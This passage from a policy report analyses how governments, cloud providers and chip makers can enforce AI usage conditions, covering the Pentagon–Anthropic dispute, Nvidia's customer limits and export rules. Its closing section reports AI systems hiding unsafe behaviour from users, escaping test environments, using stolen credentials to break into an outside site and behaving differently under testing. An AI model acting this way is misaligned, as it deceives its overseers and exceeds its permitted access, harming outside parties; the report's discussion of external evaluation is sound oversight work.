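Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a later television interview, on 20 November 2026, in which Michael said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. In Lin's account, only the two restrictions were still in dispute.

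### Threats to compel and to exclude

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

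The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's two conditions. Its regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its conditions were such terms. The government could have replied that a seller's preferences must yield to national defence. Removing a condition from a contract would also be a smaller demand than making a company retrain a model to do something it had learned to refuse. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court had to decide these questions.

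The administration chose to exclude the company instead. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

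In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. Harris and Cho describe the controls alongside the other measures, but the timing alone does not show that the dispute caused them.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

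Lin ruled on the older law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Michael had written in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found that it could not, because Anthropic has no means to reach, change or shut down the model after handing it over. Any new version needs fresh training, and the department tests it before using it. The government gave up Michael's claim during the lawsuit and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

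On 27 August Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to order a boycott by companies with military contracts. The rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment had come from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract.

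The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the ban during the case. The judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to keeping courts out of the department's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

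On 25 September the court upheld the ban by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive, and Hegseth needed only a reasonable worry that Claude might fail during an operation. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible operation. The dissenting judge thought this law requires malice too.

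Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates, both of which apply to every model developer.

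A supplier that states its conditions openly and means no harm can therefore be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that companies will stop building in safeguards if the department can designate them a risk over any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing by the full court (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

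The request was still pending at the end of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but cannot enforce the government-wide ban or the boycott.

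Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help. The lawyers' blog Notice & Comment points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

### Seven months to replace Claude

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that runs on Palantir's software, had switched months earlier.

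This is one of the few measurements of how long a supplier remains the sole source. Claude had no ready substitute in February, but by autumn the department had several. Switching was also fairly easy, because the department had a large budget, other developers were eager for the work, and Claude kept running in the meantime. The military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

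Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he would have been unlikely to say so if they missed Claude. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the government platform's missing features more than its models.

OpenAI, one of the replacements, published principles on 8 July that describe its contracts with the department. OpenAI says the contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are roughly the limits for which the department had expelled Anthropic, plus the one on high-stakes automated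 decisions.

Perhaps OpenAI's limits are softer. Amodei thought so in February, when he told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's new deal were "safety theater". An outsider would need the full contracts to see whether the limits forbid anything the law allows and who decides whether a use breaks them. Or perhaps the department could accept the limits but not a supplier that argued for them in public, which is close to what Lin found.

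### What a hard-to-replace supplier gains and risks

Anthropic had time because it was hard to replace. Trump and Hegseth called the company a danger to national security and in the same posts told it to keep supplying the military for up to six months. The government would probably have dropped a supplier with a ready substitute within days.

Anthropic refused new terms but did not use this dependence to threaten a cut-off, which it would have had no technical means to carry out. But because the department depended on Anthropic, its leaders saw the refusal as a veto, when they might otherwise have seen Anthropic as a difficult vendor. The dependence also explains the threat to use the Defense Production Act, since there is little reason to compel a supplier that is easy to replace.

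A government can hurt a supplier far beyond the account in question. The earlier model had a supplier enforce its conditions if the cost of inaction $S$ exceeded the lost profit $R$ plus the contract penalties $K$. With a government as the customer there is another term:

$$S > R + K + P$$

$P$ is the damage the government can do to the supplier's other business. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, so $R$ was smaller than that. The company estimated in court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By that estimate, $P$ is at least ten times the value of the whole agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures.

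The estimate is Anthropic's own, and Lin's injunction of 26 March prevented most of the damage. Harris and Cho also note a surge in public use of Claude. On 19 November the company listed its shares in New York and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. So a supplier can survive this kind of pressure, at least if it is rich and a court intervenes within a month, though a small one might have given in on 27 February.

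Anthropic kept its conditions but lost the customer they applied to. A monitor that wanted to keep AI out of autonomous weapons would now have to rely on the terms set by OpenAI and the other suppliers.

### What outsiders could see

Anthropic could not have enforced the two limits even if the department had accepted them. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

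Journalists and campaigners see even less, because the work is secret and an official who leaks it may go to prison. They know only what has come out in the press. Al Jazeera reported, according to Adevărul, that Claude had a part in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and other reports concerned Iran. None of these reports concerned surveillance of Americans or showed that a weapon had chosen its own targets.

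In the model's terms, the chance of detection $d$ is close to zero. If the department would lose 100 from a detected breach and its supplier were certain to act, a 1% chance of detection would make the expected loss only 1. The limits might still have constrained the department, because military lawyers tend to take signed terms seriously. This may be why the department fought so hard over limits that nobody outside could check.

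The dispute may also have made suppliers less likely to ask questions. The department cited the Anthropic executive's question to a vendor as one of its reasons for the designation. Microsoft could search its own emails after the Guardian's report on Unit 8200, but a contractor that starts a similar search about classified work may now worry about receiving the same designation. The remaining monitors are mostly inside the state, such as congressional committees and the department's inspector general, which can demand secret documents. An outside group's best chance is probably to bring them a specific question.

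### If the supplier had been a cloud provider

The government's original fear, though wrong about Anthropic, would be justified for a cloud provider, which can stop a customer's machines while they are working. The majority in Washington relied on much weaker evidence of control when it upheld the ban. A cloud company that insisted on usage conditions for military work would therefore be easier to exclude under the 2018 law, but this is an inference, and no court has ruled on such a case.

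The government would probably also find it easier to compel a cloud provider. A cloud provider sells computing time as a standard product, and the Defense Production Act was written for orders of that kind. The government could demand capacity ahead of other customers without asking anyone to redesign anything.

But replacing a cloud provider may take longer than replacing a model, because data and software have to move too. The department has prepared for this by buying cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under one shared contract since December 2022, so no single provider can easily hold out against it.

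### European customers and the American off switch

European governments worry about the reverse problem, that a supplier will cut them off on its own government's orders. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

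Microsoft gave a different version, saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Khan lost his account in both versions, but neither shows who made the decision or whether Microsoft would have kept the account running if the court had insisted.

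Khan had not broken any of Microsoft's usage conditions, so the case is weak evidence of how suppliers enforce their rules. But it convinced many European officials that an American provider can become an instrument of American foreign policy. In October 2025 the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package that a German state-owned company coordinates.

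American providers had started to respond before the report about Khan. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use in an emergency. AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. Both are examples of a *sovereign cloud*, one that a customer's own country or region can keep running and control, though the term covers quite different arrangements.

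| Arrangement | Example | Who could still stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of an American provider | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | The subsidiary at once, and the American parent under pressure from Washington |
| European operator using American software | Bleu, a French venture of Orange and Capgemini that runs Microsoft's cloud software | The operator at once, and Microsoft more slowly, by withholding updates |
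| European operator using open-source software | The court's planned move to openDesk | The operator, or its own government |

A customer moving down the table gains protection from the US government but usually gives up some features and scale. All three options may still need American chips.

### A backup works against every cut-off

A second supplier weakens a cut-off whether the reason for it is good or bad. A government that keeps a standby cloud can recover in days instead of months, which reduces the effect of an arbitrary cut-off order and of a provider's decision to stop mass surveillance by the same amount. Unit 8200 was in this position in 2025, when it reportedly moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. EU rules that make switching clouds cheaper also help customers cut off for either kind of reason.

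Local ownership can still help a monitor, because a European regulator or court can reach a European operator directly. That may make up for losing an American company's threat, which the company might never have carried out. Local ownership helps much less when the government under scrutiny owns the cloud, because the supplier and deployer then answer to the same ministers.

Microsoft's promise to go to court suggests a way to preserve some distinction between justified and unjustified suspensions. A judge can consider why someone wants a service stopped, whereas a standby server takes over whatever the reason. A cloud contract could similarly forbid sudden suspensions but allow one after an independent arbitrator has found a serious breach. This would protect the customer from suspensions driven by a foreign president's anger or a company's whim, and a monitor with good evidence of a breach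 could take it to the arbitrator.

The Pentagon would probably have called this a veto too. But if an arbitrator settled in advance which uses a contract allows, nobody would have to consult the arbitrator during an operation, which would address Michael's most practical complaint. This arrangement would not satisfy Hegseth, who wanted no limit except the law.

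## Can a dominant chip maker enforce conditions on the data centres it supplies?

A European customer that leaves an American cloud will probably still need American chips, usually Nvidia's. Nvidia seldom deals with the organisations that run AI systems. Server makers build its chips into machines and sell the machines to data centres, which rent computing to AI companies. Nvidia still tried in 2026 to influence which customers the data centres serve, and in November the American government imposed much stricter limits by law.

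### Why data centres stay with Nvidia

A data centre that drops Nvidia needs tenants who are willing to change their software. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips on a platform called CUDA. Most AI frameworks support it, and many companies have tuned their own code to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Huawei's Ascend 910C outperforms the weaker Nvidia cards that Chinese companies may legally buy in most respects, but those companies still want the Nvidia cards, partly because they prefer CUDA to Huawei's equivalent.

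Data centres have few alternative suppliers. Amazon keeps its Trainium chips for its own cloud. AMD, another American company, sells competing chips to any data centre, but its customers face the same software problem.

Nvidia also loses little by refusing a single data centre when demand exceeds supply. Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million units of one new card, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Nvidia can sell the chips it withholds from one buyer to another, so the lost profit $R$ in the earlier model is close to zero. $R$ is much larger if Nvidia refuses a whole country's customers.

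In 2024 the US Department of Justice reportedly sent Nvidia subpoenas. Competition officials suspected the company of making it harder for buyers to switch suppliers and of penalising those that did not use its chips exclusively, according to unnamed people cited in the Taipei Times (2024).

Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold, so it can only threaten to refuse future orders. That threat should work on a company that plans to keep buying newer chips, but a company set up to make one large illegal sale has little reason to care.

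### Conditions that Nvidia has not published

*Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia also requires providers in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners.

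The most disputed condition limits business with Chinese customers. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The report relies on five unnamed people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Sales staff and regional teams reportedly passed on the instruction by word of mouth. It applies worldwide but only to new contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*.

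For some providers this would be a drastic change. Suppose a provider sells 80 units of computing to Chinese companies and 20 to everybody else, and has to bring its whole business into line. It must cut its Chinese sales to 19 units or sell about 63 more units to other customers. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes another response, that the rule "will definitely hurt business".

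Nvidia has not explained why it chose 51%. One possible reason is an American export rule that already applied to chips for data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing. If 51% goes to non-Chinese customers, no Chinese customer can use more than half. Nvidia may have been protecting itself against liability, though this is an inference from the two numbers.

The secrecy makes these conditions almost useless to an outside monitor. The Guardian could hold Microsoft to its published terms of service, but a journalist who finds a data centre with 70% Chinese customers can't point to a published rule it has broken, and Nvidia can deny that such a rule exists. Reports differ on whether the 51% refers to services or to revenue.

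### Megaspeed and the "no sell" list

Megaspeed, which Bridge Data Centres dropped as a tenant in February 2026, is the best test so far of what Nvidia's private refusals achieve. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

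The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, suspecting that chips were reaching China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The order of events suggests that Nvidia acted because a government asked questions, not because its own checks had found a problem.

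It is disputed whether the listing stopped Megaspeed from buying chips. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the company kept buying after June 2025, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). RedState is a partisan outlet, and the article does not give his evidence. McGuire also asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix, and the government has not answered. This matters because a company with several subsidiaries can buy through one that is not on the list, or through a server maker that never saw the list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has announced charges against it.

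The US government banned Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia did. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, which means American exporters may not supply it without a licence. The department will normally refuse these licences, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing also covers Megaspeed's parent company, four subsidiaries and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, so it includes the related companies that Nvidia's list may have missed.

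Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months but that "Commerce has the pen". The Commerce Department has not explained the delay. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, saying a senior Commerce official had given permission, and that the investigators declined to meet. The department later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) marks these claims as allegations and includes the department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book".

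Nvidia was also poorly placed to judge this customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Press reports citing American officials described her as working for Chinese intelligence, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. There is no public evidence that the relationship affected sales, but a banker with the same tie to a borrower would still be expected to let someone else handle the account.

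Singapore's police had legal powers but still could not get enough evidence. They began their own investigation in February 2025 and asked Washington for help that September. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance", and its prosecutors cited the lack of information when they found too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over suspected false declarations. The records that could show where servers went are spread across several companies and countries, and an inspector in one country can compel the release of only some of them.

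Journalists seem to have sped up the listing. The New York Times published its first report on the suspected spy plot on 29 October, and the listing followed 25 days later. On 11 November, senators demanded that officials preserve their records, in a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026) whose footnotes mostly cite newspaper articles. But the evidence against Megaspeed had been in government files since 2024, and several agencies already wanted to act. The reporting made further delay harder for the officials who could sign the order.

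### What the November rule requires

On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule on renting computing from abroad. The rule has been in force since 19 November.

The rule addresses a gap that opened in 2023. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, and BIS had barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS did not explicitly say whether the ban covered a Chinese company that only rented time on chips in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

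Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing. The restricted countries are those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. A subsidiary based elsewhere counts as a company from a restricted country if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one.

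The set amount is 12 million in *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is then

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ chips}$$

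This matches the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays from TechCrunch. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. The table shows how low the limit is if every chip is counted as an H100.

| Computing | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 750 | 1 |
| A cluster that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, discussed renting in Europe | 8,000 or more | 11 or more |
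| A training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, as Heim and colleagues estimate it | 60,000 | 80 |
| Tencent's lease from Oracle in Southeast Asia | 100,000 | 133 |

The limit is also far stricter than Nvidia's reported 51% rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could give Chinese customers 4,900 of them under Nvidia's rule, but only 750 without a licence under the new limit.

A provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites. BIS adds up the computing at *linked data centres*, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If an operator rents 500 chips to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites, it has passed the limit of 750. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. The sites might count as linked if it joined the chips for one training run, but probably not if it used them separately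 to answer users' requests.

The rule also reaches beyond the data centre's own customers to cover access through an intermediary, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership (National Law Review, 2026). According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier may also need to consider whether a permitted customer is training or providing models for a Chinese company. Nvidia or a server maker would then have to ask about a company that has no contract with either it or the data centre.

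If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. Silence can therefore stop the supply even if nobody has proved a breach, whereas in the earlier model it helped the deployer by lowering the chance of detection $d$.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a new transfer, for which whoever holds the hardware needs permission. This applies even if that company took no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This partly makes up for Nvidia's inability to take chips back. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

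A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for some approved companies. In the five countries, American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports that identify the parties, the product, the quantity and the final destination. But American companies are not exempt from the limit on renting, so Oracle would probably need a licence to keep serving Tencent at that scale.

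BIS exempts data centres that provide computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The system must do nothing else and must not generate new content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement. A provider that rents out bare hardware will have to rely on the customer's word about how the chips are used. A customer could rent chips for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a chatbot.

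### The argument over legal authority

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. It earlier advised companies that renting out computing is a service outside its regulations, because nothing is shipped to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill but the Senate did not. WilmerHale treats this as a reason to doubt that existing law is enough.

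BIS also claims that many rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, because the chips were "for an entity" in China, and it invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A data centre that relied on the earlier guidance would have a reasonable defence, but to use it, the data centre would have to challenge the agency that decides whether it gets more chips.

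The rule's controls on shipping chips to Malaysia are ordinary export controls, so they would probably survive a court challenge better than its disputed extension to what a Malaysian company does with chips it already owns. Nvidia needs no statute to refuse a sale, so its private conditions could remain in place even if a court ruled against BIS. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the threshold.

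The government was divided. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule. The New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. If the officials who license chips do not want the limit, a monitor should expect them to grant licences generously.

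### What a monitor can use the rule for

The new rule makes Nvidia's dominance matter less. Before it, a data centre that found the 51% condition too strict could, in principle, have switched to AMD. The rule covers any advanced chip subject to American export controls, including many made in foreign factories, so AMD has to ask the same questions. It works like the joint rule in the three-cloud example, in which all suppliers have to leave together, except that the state imposes it and suppliers face penalties if they ignore it.

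The mechanism is close to ideal for an outside monitor, but it serves a different purpose. It doesn't cover safety tests, a model's behaviour or its effects on people. A data centre in Jakarta could run mass surveillance for an Indonesian ministry without breaching its conditions, while a harmless Chinese translation service on 1,000 chips would need a licence. Only the recommender exemption depends on what an AI system does.

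So a monitor's evidence counts if it shows who owns or uses the computing. A reporter who proves that a Singapore company is a front for a Chinese one can now put every supplier of that company at legal risk. Evidence that the company's model gives dangerous medical advice does not change that risk. When Senator Maria Cantwell criticised the Commerce Department in November, she relied on press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. Her complaint was only about the companies' nationality and where the chips were.

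Monitors can still try to widen the purpose. The Entity List covers activities contrary to American foreign policy as well as national security. In 2019 the Commerce Department used it against Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which researchers and journalists had documented. A campaign group could argue for a listing on similar grounds, but the government would have to agree, and a company from an allied country would probably not be listed.

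The rule's records may be more useful to monitors than its penalties. Data centres must now find out who owns their customers and tell their suppliers in writing. In early 2026, a monitor might have found that nobody in the supply chain had asked who was behind a data centre's tenant. Suppliers to the five countries also report to BIS each month when they use the American exemption. These records are confidential, but congressional committees can demand them and employees can leak them.

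### Prices, smuggling and Chinese chips

The rule's first effects appeared within days, when the banks paused the Aolani loan and Nvidia reportedly halted shipments in the region. It is too early to measure its effect on rental prices. Even before the rule, Moonshot had reportedly received a proposal to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because providers and their lenders already feared a ban.

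The price of hardware shows how much Chinese buyers would pay to get around the controls. In October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 outside China and reportedly fetched $2.8 million inside it. Ignoring bribes, transport and prison, a smuggler who loses a fraction $p$ of the racks to customs makes an average profit per rack, in millions of dollars, of

$$2.8(1-p) - 0.6$$

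This stays positive until $p$ reaches about 0.79, so the trade would still be profitable if customs seized three racks in four. US restrictions do not explain every such price. An eight-chip server with the older H200 costs over $900,000 in China, three times as much as a year earlier, although the United States licenses H200 sales there. The Chinese government is holding back import approvals, and about 600,000 H200 chips are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

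These prices have attracted smugglers. The Justice Department says 17 people have been charged, but not convicted, in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. In the largest reported case, prosecutors accuse senior employees of the server maker Super Micro of smuggling about $2.5 billion of servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). If the charges are true, some of the people evading Nvidia's conditions worked for a company through which it reaches many of its buyers.

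Seizures are small by comparison. According to Axios' *DOJ* (2025), investigators in Operation Gatekeeper seized more than $50 million of chips. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that the conduct lasted from September 2023 to November 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*. Outsiders sometimes find chips that customs missed. In October 2026, a report linked 32 restricted B300 chips to the state-owned operator China Telecom through a monitoring tool that somebody had left exposed.

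Closing one route to chips also moves buyers to another. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's shorter list of approved buyers encouraged Chinese companies to rent abroad instead of smuggling or using other routes. A limit on renting may send some of them back to smuggling. That would make monitoring harder, because a rented cluster has a landlord, a lender and billing records, while the owners of a smuggled one must hide it from everybody.

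Chinese chips also limit American control, but more slowly. Huawei expects to supply about 1.6 million AI chips this year, and total Chinese supply may reach 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas. Demand is well over 5 million. While that shortage lasts, Chinese chip makers have few chips to spare for data centres in Malaysia or Thailand, which therefore have no real substitute for American suppliers. The Chinese government is trying to end the shortage and has barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres since 2025.

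Nvidia argues that American restrictions will speed up the switch to Huawei's chips, and has said that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". The company profits if people believe this, but its reasoning about substitutes is sound. Every condition that makes American chips harder to get gives a data centre more reason to put up with Huawei's software. Once enough data centres have switched, a safety condition attached to American chips would no longer reach their customers.

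## What can a monitor do when the developer is its own supplier?

A journalist who finds misuse in a Malaysian data centre can take the evidence to Nvidia, which may refuse to sell the operator more chips. This works less well against companies such as Google, Meta or xAI, which build models and run them in their own data centres. If one of these companies breaks its own safety rules, there is no separate cloud provider to enforce them.

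In the earlier model, an independent supplier acts if inaction would cost it more than the profit and penalties it would lose by leaving. A company that supplies itself stops only if

$$S > G$$

where $S$ is what the company would lose by carrying on once the evidence is out, and $G$ is what it gains from the breach. No supplier can step in while the breach still pays.

Monitors face a similar problem with models that a company uses only internally. A developer may use a new model for months to write code and help with research before selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, but their cloud providers don't normally look at the work done on their machines, and there are no outside users to notice problems.

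Evaluators have traditionally tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, worries that a model could run without permission inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which testing the model cannot reveal. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

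Some of this has already happened. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The public knows this because OpenAI published it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This incident had an outside victim, but outsiders still needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the cause. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

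### Why a company lets a monitor in

Let $B$ be what a company gains by admitting an evaluator, including the criticism it avoids by not refusing. Let $q$ be the chance that the evaluator finds and publishes something damaging, and $D$ the damage. A company that weighs only these will consent if

$$B > q \times D$$

With invented values of $B = 10$ and $D = 50$, the company accepts an evaluator only if $q$ is below 0.2. If full access would raise $q$ to 0.5, the company will refuse, or offer a contract that limits what the evaluator can see and publish. Campaigners can win better terms by making refusal more damaging to the company. If they raise $B$ to 30, it should accept any $q$ below 0.6. Some companies may want to hear bad news for its own sake, but the formula shows why the evaluators most likely to find something may get the worst terms.

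$B$ probably rose in the summer of 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, there was Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organisations' systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

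According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which cites unnamed people, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

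### What Anthropic agreed

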